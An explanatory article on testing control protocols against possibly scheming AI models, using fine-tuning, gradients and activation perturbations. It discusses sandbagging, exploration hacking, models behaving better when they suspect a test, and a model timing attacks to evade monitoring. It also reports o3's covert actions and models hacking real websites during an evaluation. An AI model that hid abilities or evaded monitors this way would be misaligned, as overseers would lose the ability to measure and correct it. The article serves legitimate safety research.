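# Using Weight Access Without Interpretability to Test Controls on Possibly Scheming AI Models

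## What is tested, and what access to a model's weights allows

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that aims to keep a capable AI model from doing serious harm even if the model works against the people who run it. The main worry is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while covertly pursuing others. No developer can currently promise that its systems will do only what it intends, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer that deploys a model without that assurance has to rely on safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access, a second model that reviews its actions, and human checks on suspicious work. Researchers call a set of such safeguards a control protocol if it is meant to prevent serious harm even from a scheming model.

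The developer wants to know in advance whether the protocol would work. Testers can try to find out by sending the model text and reading its replies. If they have access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, they can also disturb its internal workings or retrain it without understanding what those numbers mean.

### The control evaluation

In a control evaluation, testers called the red team play the adversary by supplying a model that tries to cause harm while the safeguards are running. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch how the process could run. A blue team describes its safeguards and argues that they would stop a hostile model. The red team proposes a test of one way the safeguards might fail, and a judge decides whether the test is fair and whether the failure would matter. If the safeguards fail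 the test, the blue team changes them and a new round begins. The model can go into use once the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts.

The same authors split the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm from scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

They consider the science behind the middle factor not mature enough to support a safety argument. A control evaluation addresses only the last factor and in effect sets the other two to 1. If the evidence supports a figure of one in a thousand for the last factor, the product can be no higher than that, whatever the model is inclined to do.

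*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI control group Redwood Research, describes four steps for reaching such a figure. The developer picks a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors a model plants in company code per month. It then builds a test task that resembles the real one, gets the best performance it can out of the model on that task, and extrapolates to the deployment. The model under test serves as a bounding adversary, which should be at least as dangerous as the model it stands in for. The estimate depends critically on the third step, because when a protocol stops every attack, the developer can't tell from that result alone whether the protocol was strong or the attacker was weak.

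### Capability, propensity and the reason to look weak

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts capability, what a model can do, with propensity, what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a more exact definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The same paper distinguishes competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully and is all that evaluators observe.

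Models can recognise a test of propensity and behave better in it, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that the company, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages about possibly being in a test from o3's written reasoning, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

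A control evaluation seems to avoid this, since the red team tells the model to attack. In *Why it's hard to make settings for high stakes control*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant concludes that it does not matter whether the model can tell it is being tested. That is right about propensity, but the definition of capability includes "if it tried", and telling a model to try does not guarantee that it will.

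Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. A scheming model would have a good reason to sandbag when asked to devise attacks. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that a strong performance could cross a threshold that brings closer scrutiny or stops the deployment. A weak one might persuade the developer to settle for lighter safeguards, which the model would later face with its full ability. Redwood Research compares the model to a prisoner whose warden invites him to try to escape, to see how clever he is. A prisoner who really hopes to get out has little reason to do his best.

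Sandbagging can also mean that a model deliberately fails to learn something it could have learned. This would be a serious problem for a developer who wants useful work from the model, but it matters less for a test of safeguards, because a model cannot attack with an ability it never acquired. The red team is concerned with abilities that the model already has and hides.

Such hiding is hard to spot from scores because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) observes, underperformance is relative to a capability that the tester may not know. Poor scores can also have causes other than strategy. Redwood Research also lists an aversion to harmful tasks that survives attempts to train it away, and a habit of imitating what a human would do where another approach would suit the model better. The general remedy is elicitation, which is any procedure meant to make a model perform as well as it can on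 a task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) separates elicitation from detection, in which the tester must identify the models that are sandbagging without accusing honest ones. Elicitation is enough for a control evaluation, because the red team needs the model's full strength but does not have to know why the first score was low.

### Weights, activations and gradients

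A language model is a very large arithmetic formula. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Training sets the constants in the formula, called weights or parameters, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every prompt. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) uses three fairly small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 28 or 32 layers. Each layer in these models reads a running sum of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it.

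To get a gradient, a tester first chooses a score $S$, for example the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a correct answer. The gradient says, for each number the tester might alter, in which direction and how fast $S$ would change if that number moved slightly. A computer obtains all of these rates together by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. The numbers in question can be the weights, the activations or the numerical form of the input. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for a small step size, the update

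$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta S$$

raises the score, provided the step is small enough. Nothing in the calculation requires anyone to know what a particular weight is for.

Training consists of many such steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the tester collects examples of good performance and changes the weights to make the model more likely to write them. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

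$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of from examples. A grader gives each attempt $y$ a reward $R(y)$, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. In the simplest version, the weights move along the average of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. If every attempt earns zero, that average is zero and the model learns nothing. A model might therefore avoid certain actions during training so that they never earn a reward (exploration hacking).

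Neither method has to change all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small adapter made of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-8 adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The tester can remove the adapter afterwards.

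Researchers also use fine-tuning to create model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a problem behaviour so that researchers can study it. The usual model organism for sandbagging is the password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a certain string. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) describes how to make one by fine-tuning a capable model to imitate a weaker one whenever the password is missing. Researchers can then use the password to see what the model can really do, which they can't do with an ordinary model. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. Unlike a scheming model, a password-locked model holds back because somebody trained it to, and it needs no plan of its own.

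### From text to fine-tuning

Testers with only text access, usually called black-box access, can write prompts, give the model tools and read its answers, sometimes with the reasoning that led to them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that none does. A red team with only this access can order or coax the model to attack, but cannot force it to.

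Token probabilities show the chance the model gave each possible next token, including the ones it did not pick. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators can then measure performance directly instead of estimating it from samples. If a model gives a correct one-token answer a probability of 0.1%, a hundred samples would all miss it about nine times in ten, but the probabilities would show it immediately. Testers can also compare two versions of a model token by token, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does to find what fine-tuning changed. *Diff Mining* warns that a provider may return only the few most likely tokens, perhaps five, and that the two versions' lists may then barely overlap.

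A tester with access to a model's activations can record its internal states and, with write access, alter them. These alterations, called latent perturbations, can be random noise or chosen changes, and they can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures, including hidden triggers, are easier to find this way than by searching through inputs.

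A tester can use gradients to compute which small change would raise the chosen score fastest, instead of trying perturbations at random. This works directly on activations because they vary continuously, but text is made of discrete words, so there the gradient can at best indicate which substitutions to try.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to every later prompt. This is the first level of access at which the red team can train the model to attack and then test the safeguards against the result. Anyone who can write to the weights can also add weight noise, small random changes that require no examples or gradients. *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes training that teaches a model something new from training that changes what the model is trying to do. A tester who wants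 to uncover a hidden ability needs the second kind, but cannot tell from a higher score after training alone which kind took place.

Papers disagree about which level of access fine-tuning belongs to. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, their term for full access to a system. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on one's own data lower, in the "grey-box" range of partial access, and reserve the top level for testers who can also set the training objective. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning under a separate heading, next to source code and documentation. The classifications differ because a company can run fine-tuning on its own servers for a customer, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, without the customer ever seeing a gradient. It is safer to ask which operations a tester could carry out than to rely on these labels.

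Weight access means being able to run, differentiate and change the model, which does not require possessing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would allow this while the file stays with the developer. A developer's own red team can have full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators often have only text access, at the developer's discretion. According to Apollo Research, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators.

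### Using weights without interpreting them

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal states mean. Testers who do without it change the weights or activations, run the model on a task, and judge by what it then does. They can report that "after this change, the score rose from 20% to 70%" without taking a view on what the altered numbers represented. By contrast, a finding such as "this pattern of activations is an intention to deceive, and the pattern is present" is worthless if the tester has misread the pattern.

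Some common tools are close to the boundary between mechanical and interpretive uses of weight access. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a label such as "deceptive" or "honest". It is interpretive because its output is a reading of the model's internal state, even though training it requires labelled examples but no theory of the model. Relying on such readings led to false alarms when Taylor and colleagues' blue team used deception probes to look for sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one, but they also flagged harmless models with odd habits unrelated to sandbagging.

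Steering vectors are harder to place. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations, which the tester adds or removes while the model runs. Tan and colleagues find one by averaging a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and taking the difference. They then set the sandbagging model's activations to the honest value along that direction and compute

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after the edit} - \text{accuracy when sandbagging}}{\text{accuracy when honest} - \text{accuracy when sandbagging}}.$$

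An $R$ of 1 means that the edit restored the whole ability. $R$ measures behaviour, so the result would stand even if the claim that the direction carries an intent to sandbag were wrong. The method does need honest answers for comparison, which researchers can get on demand from a model organism but might not get from a real schemer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar case, in which researchers add the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning back into the model, and the text it then writes resembles the fine-tuning data.

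Anthropic's use of steering, by contrast, relies on interpretability. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The increase was observed directly, but concluding that the models behave worse when they believe nobody is testing them also requires accepting that the suppressed representations meant what Anthropic thought they meant.

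## The conservative view: controls must hold against any model the red team can build

A developer can justify a deployment with a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to do significant harm in a particular setting. Balesni and colleagues sketch three main arguments for a safety case about scheming. The developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that it could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, or that the safeguards would stop it. They expect the first two arguments to get harder to make as models improve. The safety case for a very capable model would therefore have to rely on the safeguards.

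Balesni and colleagues accept evidence that the model has no wish to do harm only as extra support, although showing this would be simpler. One difficulty they raise is that a model might attack very rarely, say at one in 10,000 good opportunities. Testers who staged a thousand such opportunities would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an attack, but the model would attack about a hundred times if deployment offered a million. This could happen even if the model couldn't tell the staged opportunities from the real ones.

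Nobody knows what the model intends, so people who take the conservative view want an argument for deploying it that holds whatever its intentions are.

### A stand-in for the model

The developer tests the safeguards against a bounding adversary, a substitute for the model whose intentions are known because the red team chose them. If the adversary really is more dangerous than the model, safeguards that stop the adversary should also stop the model.

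Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes for such a substitution. Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper bound on what people could achieve by prompting the model, retraining it or building tools around it. The red team stands in for those people, so what matters is mostly how its labour and skill compare with theirs. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it represents, but it could not represent everyone who might work on a model with published weights over several years.

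Generalization-bounding elicitation puts a limit on what the model might do by itself if something in the deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not. The red team builds a stand-in for the model, and there are no human users to count. An evaluation may need both kinds of elicitation, but concern about scheming calls for this one. Results from either kind apply only to the test conditions. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as the tools and training methods around the model improve.

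An invented example shows how the four steps fit together. A company wants to use a model as a software engineer and expects the model to have 50 chances a month to do serious damage. The company's risk metric is the probability that at least one attack succeeds in a month. The proxy task is a copy of the company's working environment, including its safeguards, where the adversary gets one chance to do damage in each trial. For elicitation, the red team trains the model to attack as well as it can, then runs the trials. The company extrapolates from the success rate per trial to the risk per month.

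### Why the limit holds whatever the model intends

Let $S$ be the event that the model is scheming and $H$ the event that serious harm occurs. The total risk is

$$P(H) = P(S)\,P(H \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(H \mid \text{not } S).$$

As in the three-factor formula, an upper bound on $P(H \mid S)$ is also an upper bound on the whole first term, because $P(S)$ is at most 1. Engineers can therefore accept the same bound however much they disagree about the chance of scheming.

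The second term covers harm without scheming. An honest model's mistakes are probably less dangerous than a determined attack, so the same test provides some evidence about them. The test does not cover theft of the model. Balesni and colleagues make the security of the weights a separate assumption of the safety case because a stolen copy would run without the safeguards.

Now suppose that the red team runs 300 trials and no attack succeeds. If each attack has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, and smaller for any larger $p$. The company can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the adversary's success rate per attempt. Over 50 attempts, the limit on the chance of at least one success is

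$$1-(1-p)^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

Even if the red team never succeeds in testing, the monthly risk could still be higher than almost any company would accept. The red team would need about 14,900 trials without a success to bring the upper bound on that risk down to 1%.

These statistics describe only the red team's adversary. If the red team failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the real model succeeds 3% of the time, the monthly risk is $1-0.97^{50}$, or about 78%. The statistics would still be correct for the adversary, but they would not bound the risk from the real model.

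The formula for 50 attempts assumes that they are independent and equally likely to succeed. If every attack instead depends on the same weakness, which is either there or not, the risk over 50 attempts stays near 1%. A model that learns from its failures might do better than 1% on later attempts, and then 39% would be too low. If each attempt's overall chance of success is no more than 1%, the total risk cannot exceed 50%, however the attempts are related. The 300 trials also need to be independent, because many near-copies of one attack provide much less information than the same number of different attacks.

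The risk is much lower if the company notices the first failed attempt and ends the deployment. The model then gets only one try unless it succeeds, and the monthly risk is simply $p$. More generally, let $c$ be the probability that a failed attempt leads the company to end the deployment. The risk over 50 chances is

$$\frac{p\,(1-r^{50})}{1-r}, \qquad r=(1-p)(1-c).$$

| Failed attempts that end the deployment | Risk if 1% of attempts succeed | Risk if 3% of attempts succeed |
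|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 78% |
| One in ten | 9% | 24% |
| Half | 2% | 6% |
| All | 1% | 3% |

Even a modest detection rate helps a great deal. Balesni and colleagues expect that developers would usually catch a failed attempt, but say it could go unnoticed for a significant time under some protocols. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points to an evaluation at the AI developer Anthropic in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at another company.

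A model that expects to get only one try also has a reason to wait for the best opportunity. The relevant $p$ is then its success rate at the most favourable moment in the deployment, which could be well above the average over the red team's trials.

### What the weights are for

On the conservative view, weight access is useful only for building a better adversary. Testers count the successful attacks, so they don't need to know what the model's activations mean or how the model reacts to having them disturbed.

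A red team that cannot train the model could instead prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones. In Redwood Research's analysis, this training should remove habits that appear across many tasks, such as a reluctance to do harm, as long as some of the training tasks are harmful. But it could leave in place a tendency to hold back only on the few tasks that matter most to the model. A red team that can train the model can address this by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task itself.

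The result counts as a bound only if three conditions hold. A model that would hold back in the test must also hold back during training, because otherwise the training has nothing to correct. Holding back must earn the model a worse score. The resulting changes to the weights must then reduce the holding back enough that any remainder is covered by the safety margin the developer has left between the test result and the level of risk it would accept.

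A fine-tuning service would be enough for all of this, provided it accepted examples of harmful behaviour and allowed enough training. Someone fully convinced by the conservative argument would have little reason to ask a developer for more access.

### The cost of assuming the worst

The conservative standard can be very expensive. Suppose a company puts the chance of scheming at 1%, and its tests limit the risk of harm from a schemer to 10%. The company would estimate the risk from scheming at no more than 0.1%, but the conservative standard uses the full 10%. To meet it, the company might pay for more safeguards, keep the model away from useful work or shelve it altogether, even though the model is almost certainly harmless. Building the adversary also costs money, and Balesni and colleagues note that stronger elicitation often takes more resources. The red team may also build an adversary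 far more dangerous than the real model could be.

Developers do not hold themselves to this standard in their published risk assessments. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) put the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low, but not completely negligible". It based this judgement on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and incomplete monitoring and security measures. Anthropic warned that weakening any one of these could increase the risk substantially. It gave no probability because it did not think the paths to harm were understood well enough for its staff to agree on one. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low.

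Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more formal argument. It splits the expected harm by type of misalignment and considers how likely each type is to occur, how much harm it would do, and what fraction of that harm Anthropic would fail to prevent. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that nobody has noticed. If they did, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance in this case therefore comes from the estimate that such a misalignment is unlikely, but someone taking the conservative view would set its probability to 1. thezvi doubts even the "somewhat likely", because a company has probably not guarded against a misalignment it failed to detect.

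Defenders of the strict standard can reply that any allowance for a model's good intentions is only as reliable as the evidence for them, which can change quickly. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It kept the new rating in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A limit that already assumes the model is hostile would have to change only if such incidents revealed an ability the red team had missed or a hole in the safeguards.

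The standard also does not have to apply to everything at once. Redwood Research does not think companies need to deal with all the complications of elicitation in the near term, and would accept simplifications that are easy to follow and well motivated. A company could insist on a worst-case limit where a failure would be catastrophic and accept weaker evidence for lesser harms. That answers much of the complaint about cost, but some companies would still pay to contain harmless models. How much of that spending is worthwhile depends on $P(S)$, which the conservative argument was designed to avoid using.

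### When the adversary is too weak

Under-elicitation is a more serious problem because it affects the limit itself. The 95% confidence level in the worked example protects only against bad luck in the trials. If the red team ran 3,000 trials instead of 300, again without a success, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1% per attempt, but a real model that was hiding its ability would still succeed 3% of the time.

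Anthropic ran into this difficulty with Opus 4. In one of its tests, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without getting caught. Anthropic tried prompting and some small-scale fine-tuning, but could not get the model to do this competently. It cautioned in its report that "we lack high confidence in our elicitation" and that more work on prompts or similar methods could plausibly raise the scores noticeably. Anthropic still considered deliberate deception very unlikely, because the model would have had to decide to fake the low scores without using its visible reasoning and conceal its motive almost everywhere else. That may well be right, but it is an argument about the model's intentions, and a bound on capability was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

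Tests can also become too easy. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If models already get nearly full marks, a developer can't use the scores to check whether it has elicited everything a new model can do.

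Fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to hide an ability, and experiments are encouraging in some settings, but the conditions for putting an upper bound on the model's ability can fail. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer that collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects it. The model might also hold back so rarely that doing so barely affects its average score in training. Even rare holding back would matter a lot if the safety case depended on the model failing every one of many tasks.

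The quality of the demonstrations also limits what fine-tuning can reveal. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning on good demonstrations brings out ability up to the level of the demonstrations or the model's capacity to imitate them, whichever is lower. Suppose a red team trains a model on a grandmaster's chess moves. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, its real strength was probably below that level. If it now plays as well as one, it could have been better than any human all along. Attacks written by human experts would likewise show whether the model can match those experts, but not whether it can beat them.

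The best approach for a model may also differ from the best approach for a person. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that could solve hard physics problems by deriving exact solutions or by writing a simulation. If all the training examples are derivations, the model will be less likely to try simulations, even if it is much better at them. In that case, the training would make the adversary weaker.

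Balesni and colleagues explicitly assume in their safety case that the red team is better than the model at getting past the safeguards. They see reasons to believe this for now. A red team can try again after a failure, may know things about the company's security that the model does not, and can use search engines and weaker AI systems that it trusts. But they know of no reliable way to demonstrate the assumption and are unsure whether it could hold for sufficiently capable models.

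The red team also has to want to succeed. Every flaw it finds may delay a launch, so Balesni and colleagues suggest tying part of its pay to the flaws it uncovers, not paying it in company stock, and bringing in outsiders. Outside reviews can be limited in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review for METR "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

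The evaluation must also cover the right safeguards. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended it to clarify that red-teamers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. A limit for one component applies to the whole protocol only if the developer can show that the other parts never make things worse.

A defender of the conservative view can concede all of this and still prefer that view. Every argument that a model is not capable enough to do harm depends on elicitation, and here at least the dependence is explicit, so the developer can allow for it. If the company in the example believes that the real model might succeed up to three times as often as the adversary, it can require a limit of a third of a percent per attempt instead of 1%. Showing that the adversary stays within that limit would take about 900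 trials without a success.

It is hard to know whether three is the right number. Redwood Research proposes to find out by practising on model organisms such as password-locked models. It acknowledges that these models may hold back by a different mechanism from a real schemer's, and that researchers can check only for abilities they already know how to elicit. It therefore relies partly on a theoretical argument instead. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so training should need few examples to instil it, whatever caused the sandbagging. If experiments with very different kinds of underperforming models agreed with that prediction, a developer would have better grounds for choosing a margin, at least for models not far beyond those tested.

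## The case for testing with gradients, internal perturbations and fine-tuning

The results of a text-only test depend on which prompts the red team happened to try. Suppose $s(x)$ measures how harmful the model's response to a prompt $x$ is. If $X$ contains every possible prompt and $T$ only the ones the team tried, then

$$\max_{x \in T} s(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} s(x).$$

The worst response in the test is a lower bound on how bad the model's responses can get, and we can't tell from the test how much worse they could be. Trying more prompts barely helps. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025).

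A developer who wants to argue that a deployment is safe needs an upper bound on how badly the model could behave. Che and colleagues try to get closer to one by applying a principle from safety engineering, that tests of a safety-critical system should be at least as extreme as the stresses it will meet in use. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. The equivalent for a language model is tampering, in which testers change the activations or weights directly, which nobody can do by typing a prompt, and see whether the model still behaves well. If it does, they have less reason to worry about prompts that nobody has thought of.

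The analogy is imperfect because nobody has a unit for comparing a change to a model's weights with a clever prompt. An engineer can measure the test load and the everyday load in the same unit, and so can say that a test used three times the expected load. Any building will collapse under a heavy enough load, so a collapse is informative only if the engineer knows how heavy the load was.

When a model's weights are published, tampering is itself a threat, because anyone can fine-tune the model. According to Che and colleagues, though, Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include fine-tuning. No outsider is going to disturb the activations of a scheming model on its developer's own servers, so tampering with that model in tests is useful only if it shows how the model might act in situations that the testers could not foresee or stage.

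A red team that takes the conservative view also fine-tunes the model, but only to build an adversary. Suppose two models pass every text test, but one attacks after fine-tuning on ten examples and the other needs ten thousand. The conservative red team would train both until they attack, then test the safeguards against them. Someone who favours stress tests would want to know why one model needed so many more examples than the other.

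### What text-only testers miss

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made a broader case for deeper access in outside audits of all kinds. Testers who can't try every prompt have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the results. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers who see only text also can't separate the model's behavior from the effect of its filters. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, they don't learn what the model would do if the filter failed, which a red team needs to know.

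Casper and colleagues also observe that many attacks on closed models depend on the weights of another model. An attacker can use gradients to develop a prompt against an open model and then try it on the closed one. Other methods estimate the closed model's gradients by sending it a great many queries, whereas an auditor with deeper access could calculate them directly.

Part of their case relies on interpretability. For instance, they suggest that if a classifier could not predict a user's politics from a model's activations, this would be good evidence that the model does not pander to those politics. The arguments for testing with gradients, internal perturbations and fine-tuning do not require interpreting the activations in this way.

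*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for every audit. Such access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over tampering, since the developer will not deploy the model with altered weights. A harmful answer to an ordinary prompt needs no further argument, but one produced after tampering is only a warning until the testers show that something in real use could have the same effect.

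### Searching with gradients

Suppose a tester wants to raise a score that depends on 4,096 activations. Without gradients, the tester could change each activation slightly, one at a time, and rerun the model after each change, which takes 4,096 extra runs to find the best direction for a single small step. A backward pass finds the same direction with the compute of a few runs.

For images, gradient search works so well that it dominates research on attacks. It is harder to use on text, but Casper and colleagues describe several methods that work around the problem. These methods often produce prompts that look like gibberish to people, whereas many methods without gradients produce natural sentences. A team that used only one approach would probably miss failures that the other finds. Teams can also combine the two by starting a gradient search from a human-written prompt.

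### From possible prompts to possible internal states

A tester who can write to the activations doesn't have to find a prompt at all. Split the model at some layer, so that the earlier layers turn a prompt $x$ into activations $h(x)$ and the later layers turn those into a score $g(h)$. Let $H$ be the set of all states that prompts can produce, and let $P$ be the set of states the tester is willing to consider. If $P$ contains all of $H$, then

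$$\max_{h \in P} g(h) \;\ge\; \max_{h \in H} g(h) \;=\; \max_{x \in X} s(x),$$

because enlarging a set can never lower its maximum. If even the worst state in $P$ has an acceptable score, so does every possible prompt. Mathematicians call this a relaxation: they drop a constraint (that some prompt must produce the state) to get a problem that is easier to solve. It is easier here because the tester can choose $P$ to be a continuous region, where gradients apply directly.

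The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum over $P$. A search that follows the gradient uphill may stop at a local maximum, which gives the tester only a lower bound. The search may also be unable to start. For example, suppose the score depends on one number, $g(h) = -5 + 5\max(0, h-2)$. The gradient at $h = 0$ is zero, so the search has no direction to follow, even though the score rises from $-5$ to $0$ at $h = 3$. Language models contain many components that are nearly flat over part of their input range, and a hidden trigger could behave similarly.

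The idea goes back to relaxed adversarial training, which the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger wrote about in 2019. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. But the adversary may be unable to produce an input that triggers the misbehaviour. For example, a model might attack only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor, so no tester could write that prompt. The relaxed version lets the adversary describe a situation without constructing an example of it, and the developer penalises the model if it would misbehave there.

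Similarly, in latent adversarial training, an adversary perturbs the model's activations directly, and the developer trains the model to behave well anyway. A tester can use the same kind of perturbation without the training. In the factoring example, the perturbation might put the model in the state it would reach after checking the correct factors, even though the tester doesn't know those factors.

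Casper and colleagues expect a search over latent perturbations to find some failures more easily, because the concepts that matter to a model's reasoning are more abstract inside the model than in the text. Latent perturbations also take less compute. If a tester disturbs layer 24 of a 32-layer model, the backward pass only has to cover the last eight layers. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of image models in which resistance to latent attacks was a good sign of resistance to ordinary ones.

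### How large a perturbation to allow

The tester still has to choose $P$, usually as every state within some distance $r$ of a state that the model reached. An example with only two activations illustrates why this choice matters. Let the score for unwanted output be $w \cdot h + b$, where $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -16$, and let a score of zero or more be a failure. For the current prompt, $h = (1, 2)$ and the score is $3 + 8 - 16 = -5$.

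The gradient with respect to $h$ is $w$, and its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A step of length 1 raises the score the most, by 5, when it points along the gradient. That step, $(0.6, 0.8)$, moves $h$ to $(1.6, 2.8)$, where the score is $4.8 + 11.2 - 16 = 0$. No shorter step could reach zero. Changing only the second number would require a step of 1.25, and changing only the first would require about 1.67.

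Random noise does much worse than following the gradient when there are many activations. With 4,096 activations, a random step typically moves only about 1/64 as far along the gradient as a step of the same length in the gradient's direction, and half of all random steps lower the score.

For a general radius $r$, the worst score in the example is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big( w \cdot (h + \delta) + b \big) = -5 + 5r.$$

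Suppose that some rare prompt puts the model in the state $(2.2, 3.6)$, a distance of 2 from where it started. The score there is 5, a clear failure. A tester who chose a radius of 0.5 would get a worst score of −2.5 and pass the model. The relaxation guarantees nothing here because $P$ does not contain the state that the rare prompt produces.

A large radius causes the opposite error. Suppose a second model has the same $w$ and $b$, but no prompt moves it more than 0.8 from its starting point. This model is safe because its score cannot exceed −1, but with a radius of 2 the test gives it a worst score of 5 and fails it. Any model whose score has a non-zero gradient will fail this linear test if the radius is large enough. The test also cannot distinguish the two models at any radius, because they differ only in which states prompts can produce.

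A radius of 1 means little by itself, because it depends on the scale of the activations. If the same model had activations ten times larger, with weights ten times smaller to match, it would behave identically, but the shortest step to failure would have length 10. A tester therefore has to compare the radius with how much the activations normally vary between prompts. Recording them for a wide range of prompts gives a sensible minimum for the radius, but this again covers only the prompts that somebody thought to try.

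The tester can look for a maximum perturbation radius by running the same test on a model known to lack the behaviour. If that model shows the behaviour too, the perturbation is probably creating it instead of revealing it. This works best for tests of knowledge, since a developer can train a model without material on a given subject. It is harder to obtain a model known to have no hidden aims.

The risk of creating the behaviour is greatest near the last layer, where a big enough push can produce almost any word. A tester could make a model that knows no biology answer a multiple-choice biology question correctly by pushing it towards the letter B. To avoid this, Che and colleagues optimised each attack to work on any prompt. A single fixed push cannot encode the answers to many different questions, so a higher score is better evidence that the model knew them.

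### Counting training examples

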